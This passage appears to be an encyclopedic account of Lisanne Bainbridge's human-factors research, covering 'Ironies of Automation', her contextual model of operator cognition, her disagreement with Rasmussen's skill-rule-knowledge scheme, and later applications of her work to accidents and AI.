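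Bainbridge could have cited more direct evidence on monitoring than the vigilance studies. Barry Strauch (2017), in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, describes work by Wickens and Kessel in which people detected failures better when they controlled a system by hand than when they monitored an automatic one. Strauch also describes the vigilance finding more cautiously than she did, as a decline in the quality of visual monitoring after about 30 minutes. She had little other research to consult. *Is Something Wrong?*, a later review of studies in which people watch an automated system for malfunctions, calls such work sparse.

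Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry had already made several of her points in a 1980 paper on cockpit automation, which she cited. According to Strauch, they discussed loss of skill, the decline of monitoring over time and the effect on pilots' motivation, and unlike Bainbridge they tied their concerns to particular accidents. Bainbridge extended the argument to process plants and drew on her own earlier work to explain why a person cannot simply take over from the automation.

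Strauch places the paper in the aftermath of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear power station. Investigators found that operators' errors had contributed, and some managers, designers and regulators responded by calling for operators to be removed from such systems. Strauch reads Bainbridge as explaining why this would make matters worse. The setting is plausible, since the sociologist Charles Perrow, writing at almost the same time, attributed the growing interest in human factors partly to highly publicised system failures in *The Organizational Context of Human Factors* (1982). But Bainbridge never mentions the accident in the paper. The closest she comes is using the pressurised water reactor, the type at Three Mile Island, as her example of a process that can fail too fast for anyone to help.

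The argument also rests on Bainbridge's prediction that people would always have a substantial part in automated systems, because some operations are not worth the cost of automating and because the public will not accept dangerous systems with no human in them. The first reason is economic and the second political, and either could change. If automatic systems could handle every abnormal condition, nobody would need to take over and most of the ironies would disappear. Bainbridge claimed that automation may enlarge the human operator's problems, and that solving them might take more ingenuity than automating the plant did. She did not try to show that automated plants are less safe overall than manual ones.

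### Expert systems and AI

In 1983 Bainbridge wrote mainly about machines that control a process. Within a few years engineers were also building expert systems, programs that apply specialists' knowledge to tasks such as diagnosing a fault, and had high hopes for their use in control rooms. In 1998 the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Use of Computers to Enhance Nuclear Power Plant Diagnosis and Operator Response* called them very powerful tools for supporting operators of complex plants, in normal operation and during incidents.

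Bainbridge addressed expert systems in September 1990 at a workshop in Siófok, Hungary, on technological change and its effects on work. Her paper, "Will expert systems solve the operator's problems?", fills 22 pages of the proceedings, and a French translation appeared the next year. She describes it on her website as applying the ideas of "Ironies of Automation" to cognitive automation, meaning software that takes over some of a person's thinking. She had already objected in 1983 that people who follow advice get no practice in reasoning for themselves, and that they cannot check a decision if they cannot trace its steps. Both objections also applied to such software.

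She returned to the theme when she put her papers online in 2021 and 2022. By then AI was taking over some of the thinking in office jobs, and she saw some of the same concerns arising there. She wrote that companies were introducing AI "with much enthusiasm but little thought about the wider effects". She said the 1990 paper was primitive in many ways but had at least warned there would be issues.

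## The model of complex cognition and her standing in human factors, 1984–2026

After "Ironies of Automation", Bainbridge worked on a general model of how people think during complex dynamic tasks, in which many things change whether or not anyone acts. She had already studied working storage, the choice of strategy and the effects of practice. Bainbridge (1997) argued in *The change in concepts needed to account for human behavior in complex dynamic tasks* that psychologists needed a "contextual model" to explain how people understand such tasks, and how they plan and organise what they do. Her fullest published account is a long review from 1998.

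### A cycle of thinking

In the contextual model, a person builds up an overview of the task in working storage by thinking about the task. The person uses this overview to choose what to do next and how to do it, then adds the result to the overview. Bainbridge illustrated this with an imaginary pilot who sees the "engine oil low" light come on in flight.

The pilot thinks of two explanations for the light, a faulty instrument and a real engine fault, and can choose between them by remembering how often each occurs or by looking for more evidence. If the pilot decides the engine fault is real, that conclusion becomes part of the overview and raises the question of how the fault will affect the rest of the flight. To judge whether the likely outcome is acceptable, the pilot has to consider how much it matters to reach the original destination quickly, safely or cheaply. If it is not acceptable,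 the pilot reviews the state of the other engines and the alternative landing strips, thinks through some possible actions and chooses a plan.

The steps have no fixed order, and each can affect any of the others. A pilot who has just decided what matters most on this flight may go back and look at different evidence about the engine. An experienced pilot may do several steps at once without noticing.

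People at work seldom start a task without an overview. An air-traffic controller builds one at the beginning of a shift and then fits each new aircraft into it. In another of Bainbridge's examples, two paper strips each describe an aircraft flying at 31,000 feet between the same two points. The second aircraft is due two minutes after the first and is flying faster. The controller has to combine the strips to see that the second aircraft is overtaking the first, then decide which should change height.

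Bainbridge contrasted her model with "sequential stages" models, in which information enters through the senses and passes through a series of steps that lead to a response. These models suit simple tasks, such as recognising a signal and pressing the right button, but they leave out what the person already has in mind, which can change the meaning of the same information. Her example was "the pilot turned into a mountain", which describes a crash in an accident inquiry and a transformation in a fantasy story.

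### Evidence from pilots

Much of Bainbridge's newer evidence came from experiments that the French researcher Amalberti published in 1992. In one, he asked experienced pilots to diagnose faults. In one of the problems, a crew had dealt with an engine fire on take-off and forgotten to retract the landing gear, which made the aircraft unstable as it climbed. Most of the pilots' explanations were general problems with the aircraft or problems related to climbing. Amalberti suggested that pilots change their whole set of expectations when the flight enters a new phase, and that what they know about the previous phase then becomes harder to recall.

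This fits the contextual model, but the pilots may simply have thought a crew was unlikely to forget the landing gear. Another result from the same experiment shows that such judgements matter. More American than European pilots recognised a sudden change of wind on take-off, a problem American pilots meet more often.

Amalberti also compared how four newly qualified pilots and four experts planned a mission. The novices took longer, and all four went back to at least one point they had already considered, while only one expert did. The pilots then flew their missions in a realistic simulator, where radar detected them. Some novices knew no response except to accelerate, so they slowed down beforehand to leave room for it. Accelerating took them off course into situations they had not planned for, and they made a series of separate short-term decisions. The experts had worked out in advance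 how to get back to their plan, and they strayed from it much less. Because each group had only four pilots, the experiment is more useful as an example of the value of thinking ahead than as a measurement of it.

A third experiment looked at how military pilots switch between tasks. Before starting a long task, such as analysing the radar display, they made sure that the autopilot was in the right mode. While waiting for the result of one action, they did part of another task that they knew would fit into the time. To do this they needed to know how long their own tasks would take, as well as what the instruments showed. A model in which each signal simply triggers a response does not explain this behaviour.

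### Errors, displays and prediction

The model also led Bainbridge to criticise how engineers estimate the risk of human error. They commonly divide a job into steps, give each step a probability of error and combine the probabilities. If a job has ten independent steps, each with a 1% chance of error, the chance of at least one error is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

But a pilot who has misunderstood the situation may get many steps wrong together. In the extreme case, there is a 1% chance that all ten steps go wrong and a 99% chance that none do. Errors are then rarer than the calculation suggests but far more serious. Bainbridge accepted that such methods were useful in practice, but thought they could not become fundamentally more valid while they treated the steps as independent.

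She also warned designers against giving each task its own display, because pilots and controllers move between tasks and need to see how the tasks affect one another. In the 1998 review she said nobody yet knew whether people could get an overview directly from a good display or had to build it by thinking about the task. She later wrote on her website that displaying an overview is not enough, because people build it through their own thinking. She gives no new experiment on those pages to settle the question.

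Bainbridge admitted that psychologists knew little about the overview, and that her simple diagram of the cycle left out important matters such as how people choose between strategies. She compared predicting behaviour to forecasting the weather, where "it is not possible to be right, but it is possible to be useful". The model is hard to test because, if any detail of the situation can affect what a person does next, a researcher can explain almost any action afterwards by supposing a suitable overview. It is more useful as a guide to what researchers should look for, and Bainbridge said tests in specific circumstances would always be necessary.

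### Rasmussen's scheme

Many designers used a different account of operators' thinking, the skill-rule-knowledge scheme of Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer at Risø National Laboratory. It divides behaviour into three types, which Johnson summarises in *Rasmussen*, a University of Glasgow lecture slide. In skill-based behaviour, people make practised movements without conscious control. In rule-based behaviour, they apply a procedure learned from experience or teaching. In knowledge-based behaviour, they face an unfamiliar situation, set a goal, devise a plan and see whether it works.

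An operator might hold a temperature steady with small, practised adjustments, open a certain valve in response to a familiar alarm, and reason from how the plant works when the readings fit no known pattern. Rasmussen warned that the line between the first two types is "not quite distinct" and varies with training and attention, as quoted in *Rasmussen (1983)*, an online summary of his best-known paper on the scheme.

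The scheme helped designers because each type of behaviour requires different information. Rasmussen and Lind (1981), in *Coping with complexity*, observed that operators cope with a control room full of instruments by relying on a few convenient signs of what the plant is doing. This usually works well, but a fault can change how the plant behaves and make the familiar signs misleading. Operators then have to reason about what is happening inside the plant, and a traditional panel, with one indicator for each sensor, gives them little help.

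Rasmussen and Lind proposed using computers to show the plant at several levels of abstraction. The lowest level shows the physical parts and where they are. Higher levels show what the parts do, then the flows of mass and energy, and finally the plant's purposes. During a disturbance, an operator could start at the top by judging whether production and safety were at risk, then look for other equipment that could do the job, and only then search for the broken part.

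Engineers could work out these levels largely from the plant itself, whereas Bainbridge's approach required watching people do the job first. The scheme also spread beyond control rooms, and the psychologist James Reason adopted it in his 1990 book *Human Error*.

### Bainbridge's objections

On her website, Bainbridge wrote that Rasmussen's models had no mechanisms for three things she had seen in her furnace study: building up an overview of a changing situation, actively looking for the information needed, and thinking ahead about what will happen and what to do about it. She traced this to his research on maintenance technicians, which she thought was good and detailed. A technician looking for a fault in equipment, however, is not dealing with a process that keeps changing during the search.

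Her second objection is only partly fair. Rasmussen and Lind wrote that skilled operators have firm expectations about the plant and, only when in doubt, look for just the evidence that would confirm or refute them. For this reason, they rejected a simple input-output model of operators in less familiar situations. So Rasmussen knew that people actively look for information, even if the three types of behaviour do not explain how they decide what to look for. But the expectations he and Lind described mostly concern the present state of the plant, whereas Bainbridge's operators predicted the next event and chose a response before it happened.

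Her objection about the overview is stronger. The scheme classifies what a person is doing at a given moment, but does not explain how the results of one step of thinking affect the next. This omission matters more to researchers who treat the scheme as a model of how people think than to a designer who wants a reminder that operators sometimes act from habit and sometimes have to reason.

Bainbridge also disliked Rasmussen's use of the word "skill" for one type of behaviour. In psychology and British industry, the word meant how good someone was at a task, and people can be good at reasoning too. She did not accept that practised behaviour belongs at the bottom and reasoning at the top. Someone using an office computer may type automatically while thinking hard about what to write. On the usual drive to work, the planning is automatic, but the driver still has to respond to the traffic.

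### The dispute over influence

In his tribute to "Ironies of Automation", accepted for publication in 2017, Strauch described Rasmussen as perhaps the most important influence on the paper. He wrote that Bainbridge had expanded on Rasmussen's work and applied it to automated systems. Bainbridge was grateful for the tribute but "horrified" by this claim, which she said "could not be further from the case". She wrote that for most of her working life she had been well known for pointing out that Rasmussen's ideas were inadequate.

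The dates support her account of where her ideas came from. She learned her methods in Crossman's group between 1962 and 1964 and, as she recalls, Rasmussen first published on operators later in that decade. Her thesis on the furnace study dates from 1972, and she says his model of the technicians first appeared in a report a year later. When Bainbridge explained in 1983 why operators cannot suddenly take over a process, she cited her own 1975 work. Rasmussen's best-known paper on his scheme also came out in 1983, but this proves little, because his ideas were already circulating and she discussed displays based on them.

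Strauch's evidence from the text does not establish that Bainbridge built on Rasmussen's work. He quotes a sentence in which she contrasts "knowledge-based thinking" with reflex reaction, and takes it as a reference to Rasmussen's types. It probably is, but it comes from her objection to displays based on those types. She also cites a book edited by Rasmussen and Rouse on the difficulties of large alarm systems, but this does not show that she adopted Rasmussen's types.

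Bainbridge and Rasmussen belonged to the same research community. He co-edited the 1981 book that contained her chapter on equations and routines, and the 1987 book that first reprinted her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". That paper and Rasmussen and Lind's report both draw on 1975 work by Bibby and colleagues in their opening paragraphs. In 1988 she contributed to a volume in Rasmussen's honour. She thought it generous of the editors to invite a known critic, and said she agreed with him on one group of topics.

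Later readers could easily miss the disagreement, because Bainbridge admits that she was often too polite to name Rasmussen in print. In the 1998 review she attributed the terms "rule based" and "knowledge based" only to "some people", though she did name him as the first to relate types of error to types of thinking. Strauch was right that Bainbridge and Rasmussen shared a subject and some vocabulary, but Bainbridge's argument about take-over developed from her own research.

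### Retirement and the website

Bainbridge's papers continued to appear until 1998, six years after she retired. She says that she wrote the 1997 paper before retiring and cannot remember why it came out so late. At least one earlier version exists. *The change in concepts needed to account for human behaviour in complex dynamic tasks* (Bainbridge, 1993) made the same argument and had a shorter version of the same abstract. She presented it at a conference in Le Touquet, France, in October 1993. The 1998 review cites work from 1995, so she was still writing about three years after she retired.

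That review was a chapter in an aviation handbook. Bainbridge did not update it for the second edition, published in 2009, because she had retired. Michael Dorneich revised the chapter, and it appeared under both their names. She learned of this only much later and contacted him. He had not realised that she did not know, and told her he had tried to keep to her style. She thanked him on her website for taking the chapter over, but said she had not seen the result.

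*Building up behavioural complexity from a cognitive processing element*, on Bainbridge's website, is a much revised 2022 version of an unpublished theory from the early 1990s. She proposed that many copies of one simple element, the box from her 1975 chapter, could account for all the thinking in her studies. People can fill a box from memory as well as from a display or a routine. The pilot with the warning light, for example, might remember that this light often gives false alarms.

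The contents of the boxes together make up the overview. Other parts of the theory cover how people choose a strategy and the order of their activities. Bainbridge called some of the theory speculative and said its account of learning was far from adequate.

### Later uses of the 1983 paper

"Ironies of Automation" has become much better known than anything else she wrote. Strauch found that in early November 2016 Google Scholar listed 1,800 works citing it, compared with 564 for Wiener and Curry's 1980 paper on cockpit automation and 488 for a 1990 paper on automation by Donald Norman.

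Interest also seemed to be growing. Strauch counted ten new citing works in two weeks, or about 260 a year, compared with an average of about 55 a year for the 1,800 citations over 33 years. Two weeks is too short to give a reliable rate, and a citation does not show that anyone tested the argument. Strauch suggested that the paper had overtaken Wiener and Curry's because it covered automated systems in general instead of only aircraft, it was short and easy to grasp, and readers in 1983 may have been more willing to hear about the drawbacks of automation.

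Strauch also compared the paper with later accidents. On one cruise ship, the captain and his deputy entered the wrong sea conditions into the automatic steering system, raised its turning limit and left the bridge. The second mate found the ship turning too sharply and took manual control without knowing about the settings. His corrections made the swings worse, the ship leaned 24 degrees, and 298 people were injured. This resembles Bainbridge's description of an operator who takes over without an overview of the process and sets it swinging.

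In 2010 an oil pipeline burst near Marshall, Michigan. For more than 17 hours, operators in a distant control centre thought the alarms came from a harmless gap in the flow of oil. They ran the pumps to close the gap, which pushed more oil out of the burst pipe, and the supervisors they called in agreed with their diagnosis. Strauch connected this with Bainbridge's warning that a supervisor who is out of practice cannot take over either. It fits at least as well with a point in her 1998 review, that people who have formed a consistent overview may notice only what agrees with it.

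Such cases show that the problems Bainbridge described do occur, but not how often. Strauch started from accidents, which leave out most cases where an operator took over successfully. Bainbridge had warned that automation could erode an operator's skill. Strauch also described a problem she had not foreseen, in which automation hid a lack of skill that already existed. In 1994 a turboprop aircraft crashed near Columbus, Ohio, after its captain let the speed fall too low on an approach. He had failed flight tests, partly because of difficulties with instrument approaches, and usually let the autopilot fly them.

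Researchers have also applied the paper well beyond industrial plants. In 2012 Baxter and colleagues marked its thirtieth anniversary by applying the ironies to financial trading and cloud computing. Bainbridge has heard of people using it in work on autonomous vehicles and on the automated recognition of protein structures, and has seen it mentioned in the same sentence as toddler gates. AI researchers have adapted her title, as in Mica Endsley's "Ironies of artificial intelligence" and Simkute and colleagues' "Ironies of Generative AI".

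Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, applied Bainbridge's idea of ironies to her own field. They define an irony as a solution that makes a problem larger, and argue that human factors specialists create them when they use training, procedures, design and automation to make people behave more predictably. Designers can never fully imagine how a job will be done, so people have to adapt to make the system work. In one study they cite, operating theatre staff had to complete an elaborate set-up before each heart operation so that a new monitoring system would show blood pressure in a usable way. If designers prevented this kind of adaptation, the equipment would work less well.

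### Her work on workload and cognition

Bainbridge had reached a similar conclusion by different reasoning. In the 1998 review she wrote that people decide how to meet a goal according to the circumstances, and so "are not by nature well suited to following standardised procedures". Hollnagel and Dekker do not mention this. The only work of hers they cite is "Ironies of Automation", in its 1987 reprint. Strauch's short survey of her other research concentrates on the years before 1983 and also leaves out the contextual model.

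Her other work did have readers, including Baum and Drury, whom Strauch quotes. They thought her model of the process controller a potentially fruitful way to study and measure operators' performance. Researchers have also studied the overview under the name situation awareness, which Bainbridge equated with it, so they could have taken up the subject without using her account.

Bainbridge asks on her website what became of these ideas, and whether people still model complex thinking as a line from input to response and expect a person's sense of workload to match the objective demands of the task. She offers no answer. Her model may have received less attention than "Ironies of Automation" partly because of how she published it. "Ironies of Automation" is short and needs little background. The 1998 review runs to 74 pages in her online copy and first appeared in a book for aviation specialists,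 and she never formally published the full theory behind it.
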